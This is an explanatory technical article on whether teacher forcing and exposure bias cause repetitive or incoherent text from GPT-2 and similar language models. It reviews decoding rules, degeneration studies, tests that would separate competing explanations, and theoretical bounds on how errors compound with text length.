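# Does teacher forcing cause the failures of machine-generated text? Evidence from GPT-2 and similar models

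## Teacher forcing, the failures of generated text, and the explanations on offer

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most models that write fluent prose are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the tokens before it. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a well-known example. During training on human-written text, the model receives the true preceding text at every position and predicts the next token. This procedure is called teacher forcing. When the model later generates text, the preceding text consists more and more of tokens it has chosen itself.

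Text from these models can fail in ways that human text rarely does, most noticeably by repeating one phrase indefinitely. According to the exposure bias hypothesis, a model that has only continued human text during training does worse when it has to continue its own, so its errors build up as it writes. Other researchers blame the training loss, the procedure that picks each token, the training data or the network itself, and they have tested these ideas mostly on GPT-2 and similar models.

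### One sentence in training and in use

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) uses the example sentence "I took a long walk". Suppose each word is one token. In teacher forcing, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lays it out, training uses two copies of the sentence. The input copy has a start marker in front, and the target copy is shifted by one place so that each input token lines up with the token that should follow it. Suppose also that after "I took a" the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "long", and that it always picks the most probable token when generating text.

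| Step | Prefix in training | Correct next token | Prefix in use | Token the model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | I | (start) | I |
| 2 | I | took | I | took |
| 3 | I took | a | I took | a |
| 4 | I took a | long | I took a | walk |
| 5 | I took a long | walk | I took a walk | in |

In training, the low probability for "long" increases the loss at step 4, but step 5 still begins from "I took a long". In use, "walk" enters the prefix and every later prediction depends on it. This does no harm here, because "I took a walk" is good English. But the prefix at step 5 is now partly a model prefix, meaning text that the model produced, and the model was trained only on human prefixes.

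The score that training minimises is the likelihood loss, the sum over all positions of the negative log-probability that the model gives to the true next token:

L = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

If the model gives the five words of the example probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.4, the loss in natural logarithms is about 8.5, or 1.7 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here about 5.5, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity is the standard measure of a language model, and lower is better. Researchers normally compute it on human text with human prefixes, so it doesn't measure how well a model continues its own writing.

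Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, points out that teacher forcing follows directly from the maximum-likelihood loss. The chain rule splits the probability of a text into a product of next-token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens that actually came before. Maximising the probability of human text therefore requires conditioning on human prefixes, and conditioning on the model's own tokens instead optimises a different objective.

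### From probabilities to text

A trained model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses those probabilities to choose one. Suppose that after "I took a" the model gives 0.40 to "walk", 0.25 to "long", 0.15 to "break" and 0.10 to "photo", and spreads the remaining 0.10 thinly over the other 50,253 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The common decoding rules then behave as follows.

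| Decoding rule | Procedure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Always take the most probable token | "walk", every time |
| Beam search | Keep the b most probable partial texts, extend each by every possible token, keep the best b again | With b = 2, "walk" and "long" both survive to the next step |
| Ancestral sampling | Draw at random from the full, unmodified distribution | "walk" 40% of the time, one of the 50,253 rare tokens 10% |
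| Temperature t | Divide the model's raw scores by t before turning them into probabilities, then draw | At t = 0.5, "walk" 63% and the rare tokens almost never |
| Top-k sampling | Keep the k most probable tokens, rescale them to sum to one, draw | At k = 2, "walk" 62%, "long" 38% |
| Nucleus sampling | Keep the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, rescale, draw | At p = 0.75, "walk" 50%, "long" 31%, "break" 19% |

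Beam search is used because greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. For example, if the next word is "walk" with probability 0.40 and "long" with probability 0.25, greedy decoding chooses "walk". If the best continuation of "walk" has probability 0.3, that path scores 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12. If "walk" follows "long" with probability 0.6, that path scores 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which is higher. Beam search is an approximation because an exact search over all possible texts is not feasible.

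Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They argue against a fixed k because the shape of the distribution changes from one position to the next. When hundreds of tokens are reasonable, a small k makes the text bland. When only one or two are reasonable, a large k lets in bad candidates, and rescaling raises their probability.

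### What goes wrong

Holtzman and colleagues popularised the term "text degeneration" for bland, repetitive or incoherent output from a model that scores well on next-token prediction. Its most recognisable form is the repetitive loop. In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen (2021) had GPT-2 continue a passage about the game Anki Overdrive by greedy decoding, and the output settled into "a bit of a hit that was a bit of a hit that". Greedy decoding led to a loop in 93% of their passages. Beam search does not prevent such loops. When Holtzman and colleagues used a beam of 32 with a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the model began a plausible news story about unicorns and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

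Another failure is the overuse of common words. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer model with the likelihood loss and recorded its most probable next token throughout a held-out set of human text. Those predictions contained 11,600 distinct tokens, against 18,900 in the text itself. They also repeated a token from the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the human text. The prefixes were all human, so a mismatch between training and generation prefixes cannot account for either gap. The gaps also don't show by themselves that the model's probabilities are wrong. Always taking the most probable token would favour common words even if the probabilities were perfect, because rare words are seldom the most probable choice.

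Random sampling causes the opposite problem, drift and incoherence. When Holtzman and colleagues used ancestral sampling to continue a sentence about stranded whales, GPT-2 wandered off to seabirds and Adelaide Airport and invented a species, the "umidauda". They then measured the perplexity of the generated passages under GPT-2 itself. Human text scored 12.38, text from ancestral sampling 22.73 and greedy text 1.50. The model thus finds human writing much less predictable than greedy text but more predictable than sampled text, and the two failures need not have a single cause.

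GPT-2 became the test case for both practical and scientific reasons. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four sizes of it, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on WebText, a collection of about 8 million web documents. They trained it only to predict the next word, with no later stage of human feedback that might also have shaped its output. The output was good enough to make its failures puzzling. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported repetitive text, abrupt changes of topic, and descriptions of fires burning under water. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions because it feared misuse. In May 2019 it released the 345-million-parameter version, along with a subset of WebText and about 250,000 samples of output for each model and setting, so outsiders could compare human and machine text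 directly. Chiang and Chen say they chose GPT-2 because no other publicly available model at the time had been trained on so much text.

### Where the idea of exposure bias came from

Teacher forcing is much older than GPT-2. The usual citation is *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989), which used it with recurrent networks, models that process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state. The term may predate that paper, since *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pearlmutter, 1988) mentions it in an abstract dated 31 December 1988.

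The worry about what happens after a mistake arose in work on self-driving vehicles. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) described a small neural network, trained on simulated roads, that steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images. He was considering whether it could learn by watching a human driver instead, but foresaw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn to return to the middle of the road after an error. In a follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he solved this by shifting and rotating each camera image in software to produce 14 extra views in which the van appeared to be off course, then calculating the correct steering for each by geometry.

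Text has no such geometry, so nobody can calculate the one correct word to follow an arbitrary prefix that a model has written. Taking the word from the human sentence instead can give the model a bad target. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". If training still uses the fifth word of the human sentence as the target, the model learns to write "walk" twice.

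In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues extended the concern to generated text. They worked on image captioning, sentence parsing and speech recognition, and warned that an early mistake, once fed back as input, can push a network into internal states it never reached in training, where it makes more mistakes. Later that year, Ranzato and colleagues called this discrepancy between training and generation "exposure bias".

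That name covers two claims. The first, that training uses human prefixes and generation uses model prefixes, is a fact about the procedure. The second, that this difference does serious damage, is an empirical claim, and the papers of 2015 supported it mainly by showing that their remedies improved scores. Such gains can have other causes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether their method had improved parsing by reducing the mismatch or only by curbing overfitting, the tendency to fit the training examples too closely. Schmidt argued more generally in 2019 that nobody had separated exposure bias from ordinary failure to generalise.

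### Five explanations

- Prefix mismatch is the exposure bias hypothesis itself. The model makes small errors early on, its prefix stops resembling anything in the training data, and its predictions get worse as a result. Chiang and Chen proposed this as a cause of GPT-2's loops.
- The loss is the main culprit for Welleck and colleagues. The likelihood loss rewards good probabilities across the whole vocabulary and pays little attention to whether the top choice is right. It also scores one token at a time and never a finished text.
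- The decoding rule may be at fault even if the model is reasonably good. Holtzman and colleagues argue that people avoid stating the obvious, so a search for the most probable text finds text that people would not write, while ancestral sampling goes wrong by drawing from the unreliable tail of rare tokens.
- The data may teach the failure. Human language contains repetition, and a model that learns from a fixed corpus may reproduce or exaggerate it. A related suggestion is that a fixed corpus carries no information about what people use language to achieve.
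- The network may be biased or too weak. GPT-2 is a Transformer, a design in which each position can draw directly on all earlier ones, and that may make it too ready to copy. It may also lack the capacity to represent human text accurately: Radford and colleagues reported that all four sizes still underfit WebText, so none of them had learned all that the data had to offer.

These explanations overlap. Welleck and colleagues object to the loss partly because it lets errors accumulate during generation, which is close to the prefix-mismatch explanation. Holtzman and colleagues locate the problem in decoding, but they also describe a similar effect in GPT-2 under ancestral sampling, where each unlikely token makes the next prefix harder to continue. An experiment that supports one explanation may therefore support another too, unless the two predict different results.

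The problem has not disappeared with newer models. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained small models to transcribe scanned documents, using looping outputs as examples of what to avoid. The two models they released still had degeneration rates of 0.20% and 0.40%.

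## What would have to be observed if exposure bias were the cause

Nobody disputes that models train on human prefixes and generate from their own, or that GPT-2 falls into loops. The exposure bias hypothesis says that the mismatch produces the loops. For that to be true, a series of events has to take place:

1. During training the model receives only human prefixes.
2. When it generates, it picks a token that a person would be unlikely to write at that point.
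3. The token joins the prefix and puts the network in an unfamiliar state, meaning that the internal numbers it computes from the prefix are unlike those it computed in training.
4. In that state its next-token predictions are worse, so more mistakes follow.
5. The mistakes build up into a failure that a reader can see.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) still treats this series as established: a model drifts, fails to recognise its error and keeps reasoning from the flawed text until the logic collapses. But any step can fail to lead to the next. An unusual token may do no harm, as in "I took a walk". The network may handle a prefix unlike those in its training data, or it may return to reasonable text after a damaged prefix (self-recovery). Steps 2 to 4 therefore need evidence of their own.

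### Two necessary conditions

Chiang and Chen turned the series into two conditions that researchers can check. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the position where a failure begins, for example the first token of the span that will repeat. If exposure bias caused the failure, then:

- The text before ρ already contains mistakes. It reads unnaturally, and human writing would contain it only with low probability.
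- The mistakes are large enough to put the model in a state unseen in training.

Almost every long passage is new to GPT-2, whoever wrote it, because its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ different prefixes of 50 tokens. "Unseen" therefore has to mean more than new. Chiang and Chen instead count the states computed from human text that lie close to the state in question.

Exposure bias can explain a failure only if both conditions hold. If the text before ρ reads like ordinary human writing, there is no early mistake to start the series. If the model is in a familiar state when it fails, its training covered that situation.

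The two conditions together are still not sufficient, because other causes can meet them. If the likelihood loss has left a model with poor probabilities everywhere, its text will go wrong early and lead to unfamiliar states, but the model would have failed after a human prefix too. Greedy decoding could produce similar results even with a perfect model. People do not always choose the most probable word, so greedy text would be unusually predictable, and its states could lie far from those of human text. Only the requirement of low probability would distinguish this case, because very predictable text has a high probability.

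The conditions also don't cover step 4. They concern the prefix and the state, and a model can be in an unusual state and still predict well. Chiang and Chen found signs of both conditions in GPT-2 but concluded only that exposure bias is likely to be a partial cause of the model's loops.

### What starts a loop and what keeps it going

A failure may have one cause that triggers it and another that sustains it. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) examines separately why a model repeats a sentence and why it then gets stuck. For getting stuck, it reports a self-reinforcing effect, in which the probability of another repeat rises with the number of times the sentence already appears in the prefix.

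Exposure bias could explain why loops persist, because prefixes full of repetition are rare in human text and the model would never have learned how to leave them. But Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) showed in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that a model can also learn to loop from its training data. They trained small Transformers on walks through a network of points. At each step, a walk moved on with probability 0.7 or jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. In one version, one training example in a thousand was a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the next point. The trained model's probability of going back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

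A perfect predictor would behave similarly. An ordinary walk makes one such round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and five in a row with probability about 0.0004. After five round trips, there is about a 71% chance that the walk is one of the rare endless ones. The loop continues in this case because the repetitive prefix is familiar.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same loop. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia, a family of open language models, the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and used greedy decoding. The 1.4-billion-parameter version began to repeat itself in 82% of cases. They then gave the model each repeated span twice, with no natural text before it, and it produced the same loop. After natural text, the model was confident from the first cycle, but after the bare repetition its confidence started low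 and rose. Two of its attention heads, the components that draw on earlier positions, were active in both kinds of loop. After natural text, their activity peaked only at the second cycle, once the prefix contained something to copy, so some other mechanism must have started the loops that followed natural text.

Rising confidence or growing error after ρ would appear no matter how the loop began, so neither is good evidence of what triggered it. Similarly, Pipis and colleagues say that errors that compound during generation can speed up a loop, but that loops can arise without them.

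### Does the harm grow with length?

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) splits the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that model-written prefixes hurt generation compared with human-written ones, and the second is that this harm increases as the text gets longer. The first could be true without the second.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, under exposure bias, accumulated error should grow faster than the length of the text. Accumulated error is the total gap between the model and a source of correct probabilities. Suppose a model's error after human prefixes averages 0.10 per token. If prefixes written by the model add a fixed 0.01 per token, the total error is 11 after 100 tokens and 22 after 200. If they add 0.001 at the first token, 0.002 at the second and so on, the total is about 15 after 100 tokens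 and 40 after 200. Only the second total grows faster than the text, because earlier errors lead to further ones.

The share of texts that have failed by a given length is a worse measure, because it rises even if the model never gets worse at predicting. If every token carries a constant 1% risk of starting a loop, 63% of texts will be looping after 100 tokens and 87% after 200. A fault in the decoding rule could produce the same curve.

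He and colleagues also built a toy example of a model with strong exposure bias. Each text is two letters, each A or B, and all four combinations are equally common. The model writes A first with probability 0.9. After A, it writes another A with probability 0.9 instead of the correct 0.5, and after B its probabilities are correct. Its error is 0.4 after A and zero after B. Human texts start with A half the time, which gives an average error of 0.2. The model's own texts start with A 90% of the time, which gives 0.36, or 1.8 times as much.

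He et al. doubt that teacher forcing would produce such a model. If the model is more accurate after B, it has probably seen more texts that start with B, and then it should also write B first more often. This is a serious objection, since it implies that a model trained with the likelihood loss should seldom generate prefixes after which it predicts poorly. The objection is weaker for long texts, where many small risks add up, and for other decoding rules, because the decoding rule also affects which prefixes the model generates. Greedy decoding would start every text with A and raise the average error in the toy example to 0.4.

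### Three stronger tests

The series of events also implies three tests that are harder to pass by accident. They are inferences from the hypothesis, not a published checklist, although He and colleagues based their experiments on the idea behind the first.

If exposure bias were the cause, a human prefix should remove the failure. Suppose a model starts to loop at position 200 of a text, and everything before that point is replaced with a human passage on the same subject. When the model continues with the same decoding rule, the loop should vanish or come much later. If the model loops just as soon, the mismatch between human and generated prefixes was not needed to cause the loop. The test is strict only for the first token after the human passage, because the prefix for every later token includes the model's own choices.

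Pipis and colleagues tried the reverse, keeping the prefix and changing the model. They took the text that a small reasoning model had written just before it began to loop on a mathematics problem, and gave it to the larger model whose output had been used to train the small one. The larger model continued without looping and made progress. Evidently the prefix could still be continued well, and the small model looped because its predictions were poor. It remains unclear whether they were poor because the prefix was unfamiliar or because the small model had never learned that kind of reasoning well.

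**Next-token predictions after human prefixes should be sound.** Under the hypothesis, the damage comes after the model's first mistake. If the probabilities are already badly wrong after human text, an ordinary learning error can explain the failure. Every model makes some errors after human text, so the question is how much of the failure they account for. *DistillLens* (2026) addresses this in work on distillation, which trains a small student model to match a larger teacher model. It measures the student's error after its own prefixes, subtracts the error expected after prefixes written by the teacher, and attributes the excess solely to the student's own prefixes. The difference shows how much worse the student does on its own text, but not whether training on such text would have helped, as exposure bias implies.

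**Changing only the training prefixes should reduce the failure.** This comes closest to an experiment on the supposed cause, but changing the prefixes without changing anything else is very hard.

### Why the prefixes and the loss are hard to separate

The chain rule makes teacher forcing part of the likelihood loss, so a researcher can't switch it off without changing the loss. If the last factor in the likelihood of "I took a" were p(a | I take) instead of p(a | I took), the product would no longer be the probability of any text.

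He and colleagues point out that minimising the likelihood loss also minimises a standard measure of the gap between human text and the text that ancestral sampling draws from the model. If training closed that gap completely, model prefixes and human prefixes would follow the same distribution. Exposure bias can therefore arise only if training leaves a gap. The training data may be too limited, training may stop short of the best solution, or the model may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly.

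A researcher can change the loss and keep the human prefixes, for instance by adding a penalty for repeating earlier tokens, as Welleck and colleagues did. But a researcher can't change the prefixes and keep the likelihood loss. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) showed this for scheduled sampling, the method of Bengio and colleagues. At each position, scheduled sampling makes a weighted random choice between giving the model the true preceding token and giving it its own prediction, while the target always comes from the human text.

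In a language with only two texts, "New York" and "Los Angeles", each equally common, a model that always receives its own first word in training will often see "Los" when the human text says "York". The best it can do is ignore the first word and give "York" and "Angeles" 50% each. If a fair coin decides whether it receives the human's first word or its own, it still learns to follow "Los" with "York" a quarter of the time. Training on the model's own words changes what the model is trained to predict as well as the prefixes, so neither success nor failure would clearly show whether exposure bias is the cause.

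Huszár blames the loss. The likelihood loss penalizes a model heavily for giving real text too little probability, but only lightly for giving some probability to nonsense. A model that cannot fit human text exactly will therefore spread its probability too widely and sometimes generate a prefix that no person would write. This explains step 2 without relying on the training prefixes.

Other remedies openly combine the two changes. Ranzato and colleagues listed the prefix mismatch and the word-by-word loss as separate drawbacks, but their main method removes both. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, reduced invented content in translations with Minimum Risk Training, which trains a model on its own candidate translations and scores each one as a whole. They conclude that exposure bias is partly responsible for the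 invented content, but the new loss could have contributed to the reduction.

On-policy distillation comes closer to a clean test. It trains a student model on the student's own text, and a teacher model supplies the target probabilities, so the targets fit the prefix. If a second student learned from the same teacher with the same loss but on human-written prefixes, the two training setups would differ in little besides the source of the prefixes.

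### Schmidt's objection

Schmidt questions whether exposure bias is a separate problem. He argues that a model with enough capacity can match its training distribution under teacher forcing, so teacher forcing is not the obstacle. In his view, what researchers call exposure bias is a lack of generalisation, judged by a measure other than likelihood that they usually don't state.

He illustrates this with sentences that a model might generate but that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. Some are good English and one is malformed. Test-set likelihood does not distinguish between them, because probability assigned to either kind reduces what is left for the test sentences by the same amount. To call the malformed one a failure, a researcher needs another standard, such as human judgement or similarity to known text.

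The objection makes the hypothesis more precise without refuting it, because step 4 describes poor generalisation to unfamiliar prefixes. But if Schmidt is right, any method that improves generalisation should help, even one that never shows a model its own output. Bengio and colleagues ran a control of this kind on image captions, replacing some true tokens with random words from the vocabulary. On CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions, ordinary training reached 89.5, training with random words 90.9, and training with the model's own predictions 92.1. Random words alone therefore produced about half of the gain. The rest is consistent with exposure bias, though a single set of captioning results is weak evidence.

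### What each explanation predicts

Each row below assumes that one explanation is the whole story. Real models may well combine several, which would blur the differences.

| Explanation | Text and state before the failure | Human prefix in place of the model's own | Predictions after human prefixes | Harm from model prefixes as text gets longer | Change only the training prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
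| Prefix mismatch | Unnatural text, unfamiliar state | Failure vanishes or comes much later | Sound | Grows | Failure becomes rarer |
| Loss | Probably unnatural and unfamiliar | Failure remains | Already distorted | Need not grow | Little change |
| Decoding rule | Too predictable under greedy decoding, too erratic under ancestral sampling | Failure returns under the same rule | Sound, at least for the likeliest tokens | Depends on the rule | Little change |
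| Training data | May resemble repetitive training text, so the state can be familiar | Failure remains, above all after repetitive passages | Faithful to the data, including its faults | Need not grow | Little change unless the data change too |
| Network | No mistake needed | Failure remains wherever there is text to copy | Tilted towards copying, or generally inaccurate | May grow as there is more to copy | Little change |

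## What theory says about errors that build up during generation

Part of the dispute over exposure bias is mathematical. A few results relate a model's likelihood loss to the text it generates and show how fast errors can grow with length. They hold for any autoregressive model that meets their assumptions, so the main question is whether GPT-2 does.

### What the likelihood loss measures

Let P(w) be the probability that a person writes the whole text w. Let Q(w) be the probability that the model produces w by ancestral sampling. An appendix by He and colleagues relates the loss to these two quantities, and the derivation has four steps:

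1. By the chain rule, the log-probabilities that the model gives to the successive tokens of w add up to log Q(w). The likelihood loss on w is therefore −log Q(w).
2. Averaged over human text, the loss is E[−log Q(w)], where E is the average over texts drawn from P.
3. Adding and subtracting log P(w) gives E[−log Q(w)] = E[log(P(w)/Q(w))] + E[−log P(w)].
4. The first term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The second is the entropy of human text, its built-in unpredictability, which no change to the model can affect.

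In short:

average likelihood loss = KL(P‖Q) + constant

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. Exposure bias can therefore arise only if the model's fit is imperfect.

In the two-letter toy model of He and colleagues, the error is 1.8 times as large after the model's own prefixes as after human ones. The model's loss is 2.15, while a perfect model's would be ln 4, or about 1.39. The first letter, where the model writes A 90% of the time instead of half, accounts for 0.51 of the excess, and the second accounts for 0.26. Most of the excess therefore comes from the fault that leads the model to its bad prefix so often, and training could remove that fault just by matching how often texts begin with A.

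This supports He and colleagues, who doubted that likelihood training would produce such a model. Their argument holds for a model that can adjust every probability separately. Suppose 60 of 100 training texts happen to begin with A. Training sets the probability of A to 0.6 and learns the second letter from 60 examples after A and 40 after B. The expected error is then about 0.051 after A and 0.063 after B. The average is 0.057 over human prefixes and 0.056 over the model's own, so random variation in the data makes the model slightly more accurate on its own prefixes.

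The argument fails for a misspecified model. Suppose a third word follows each of Huszár's two texts, "New York" and "Los Angeles", and people write a mixed name such as "New Angeles" once in 1,000 texts. A model that cannot use the first word when it predicts the second will, after ordinary likelihood training, write a mixed name half the time. Its error on the third word might be 0.02 after an ordinary name and 0.5 after a mixed name, which it has hardly ever seen. Its average error on that word would then be about 0.02 after human prefixes and 0.26 after its own, which is about 13 times as high.

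### The quadratic bound

The classic worst-case result comes from imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's choices. Text generation fits this setting if the expert is a human writer, each state is a prefix and each action is the next token. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound, so that the learner's excess cost over the expert grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that if the learner's choice differs from the expert's with average probability ε in the states the expert visits, the learner's total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

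One factor of T comes from the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point, which is at most Tε. The other arises because, after leaving, the learner may incur the maximum loss at each of up to T remaining steps.

The bound is tight, meaning that some problems really do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen and give a formula for its expected number of mistakes. The same formula describes a text of two symbols in which each symbol determines the next. One slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip happens to flip the text back. With an error rate of one in 1,000 after correct prefixes, the numbers are:

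| Length of text | Expected mistakes after correct prefixes (Tε) | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.05 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 500 tokens | 0.5 | 92 | 250 |

A text ten times as long has 75 times as many mistakes in the example, and the bound rises a hundredfold.

The theorem assumes that the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and that ε counts every choice that differs from the expert's. It assumes nothing about what the learner does in states the expert never visits, so its upper bound covers the worst case. A particular model's total loss may be far below that bound.

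Counting every different choice as a mistake also works poorly for text. If two people each toss a coin to choose between "walk" and "long" after "I took a", they will disagree half the time, though neither is wrong. When Arora and colleagues later applied the quadratic bound to GPT-2, they instead compared the model's probabilities with an oracle's.

The growth is slower if mistakes are recoverable. Suppose that one wrong choice adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε. With u = 3, 500 tokens and an error rate of one in 1,000, the bound is 1.5 instead of 250. But here ε is the error rate in states that the learner reaches, which teacher forcing does not measure or control. Their method DAgger does this by letting the learner act, recording what the expert would do in each state the learner reaches,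 adding those choices to the training data and training again.

### How the likelihood loss can avoid compounding

The quadratic bound long seemed to be the price of learning only from an expert's recorded behaviour. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this depends on the loss. They studied the logarithmic loss, which for text is the likelihood loss, and assumed that the set of models available to training includes one that matches the expert exactly. If the set contains M models and training uses n texts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained model satisfies

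D² ≤ 2 log(M/δ) / n

Here D is the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, applied to whole texts. The length of the texts does not appear in the bound.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that if each whole text gets a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below the human average. With a million candidate models, 10,000 training texts and δ = 0.01, D is at most 0.061, whether the texts have 50 tokens or 5,000. A real network has infinitely many possible settings, so its bound replaces log M with a different measure of complexity.

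This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound, because a per-token error rate doesn't show how the errors are spread across texts. A rate of one in 1,000 over texts of 500 tokens could mean that one text in 1,000 is wrong throughout, or that half the texts contain one mistake each. If a single mistake ruins the rest of a text, the second case is far worse, and a bound that starts from the per-token rate has to cover that case.

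Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a text. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, this probability is the same on the expert's texts as on the model's. This is because the first departure always follows a prefix that the expert would also have written, and the model is trained on the expert's prefixes.

The result depends on using the same parameters at every position, as Transformers do. If each position had its own parameters, longer texts would require learning more parameters, and the dependence on length would return.

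It also returns if every token earns a separate score, so that a text of T tokens can lose up to T points. If the expert always makes the same choice, the loss then grows in proportion to T. If the expert's choices vary, as a human writer's do, the number of training texts needed can grow with T². Methods like DAgger, which train on the learner's own states, have the same limit, so teacher forcing doesn't cause it.

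Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and performance did not fall as the tasks got longer. In simplified tests on language generation, performance depended little on length, though they describe these results as more nuanced.

### When no available model fits

The assumption that some available model matches human text exactly is hard to defend for GPT-2, since all four sizes underfit WebText. Rohatgi and colleagues examine what happens without it. They compare the trained model with the best available model, meaning the one with the smallest Hellinger distance from the true distribution. Their approximation factor is how many times larger the trained model's squared distance can be than the best model's when training data are plentiful. A factor of 1 would mean that training finds the best model.

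With the likelihood loss, this factor can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best model has a squared distance of at most ε², but training selects one whose squared distance is of order ε²T for a text of T tokens, up to a ceiling. If ε² is 0.0001, the trained model's squared distance is about 0.005 for 50 tokens and 0.5 for 5,000, ignoring constants.

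A made-up example shows how the loss can select the wrong model. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 human texts are prose and one is a table of numbers. A specialist model reproduces prose perfectly but gives tables very little probability, which adds 5 to its loss per table token. A generalist model is slightly wrong everywhere, which adds 0.004 per token in every text. The average extra loss per token is 0.005 for the specialist and 0.004 for the generalist, so training selects the generalist however long the texts are.

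The specialist's output differs from human text only by lacking one text in 1,000. The generalist's small errors hardly show over 10 tokens, but over 1,000 they make its texts very different as a group from human ones. The difference can grow this way without exposure bias, meaning worse predictions after model prefixes than after human ones. The generalist could predict equally well after both. Its errors add up because the loss gave great weight to rare texts that the specialist could not handle.

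Misspecification doesn't always amplify errors. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the likelihood loss still avoids amplification if some available model is close to human text in χ²-divergence, a stricter measure that becomes very large when a model gives real text far too little probability. The specialist doesn't meet this condition because of the tables.

Rohatgi and colleagues then asked how much a better training method could help:

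| Method | Approximation factor for texts of T tokens |
|---|---|
| Likelihood loss, with no probabilities close to zero | Can grow in proportion to T |
| Likelihood loss, worst case | Unlimited |
| Their modified next-token loss | About T, ignoring logarithmic factors |
| Any loss that adds up a score for each token | At least in proportion to T in the worst case |
| The ρ-estimator, a statistical method that is impractical to compute | Constant |

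They call the limit in the fourth row the next-token prediction barrier. The ρ-estimator shows that the training data contain enough information to avoid amplification, but no loss that adds up token scores can avoid it in every case. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can make the amplification factor nearly independent of length for a simple class of models with fixed features and adjustable weights. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed constant.

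The barrier matters for exposure bias because it also applies to the losses in online imitation learning, where an expert supplies targets for the learner's own states. On-policy distillation usually uses losses of the same form. Training on the model's own prefixes instead of human ones may still help a particular model, but in the worst case it does not remove the growth with length.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

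Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a simpler and better-known argument that errors must build up. If each token has probability e of taking a text outside the set of correct answers, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 1%, this is 37% after 100 tokens. In this argument, better training can slow the decline but cannot stop it. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 at 0.1%.

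Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The independence assumption matters less than the other two. If e₁ is the risk of an error at the first token, e₂ the risk at the second if the first was correct, and so on, then the probability that all n tokens are correct is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whether or not errors are independent. This probability falls exponentially with n if the risks stay above some fixed positive level, and more slowly if they shrink towards zero. Each risk assumes that all earlier tokens are correct, so the argument would apply equally to a model with no exposure bias.

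Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the risk does shrink for most tokens. Only a small share, about 9% in one study they cite, depends on distant context. The other tokens become easier to predict as the text gets longer. Their formula therefore has two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ
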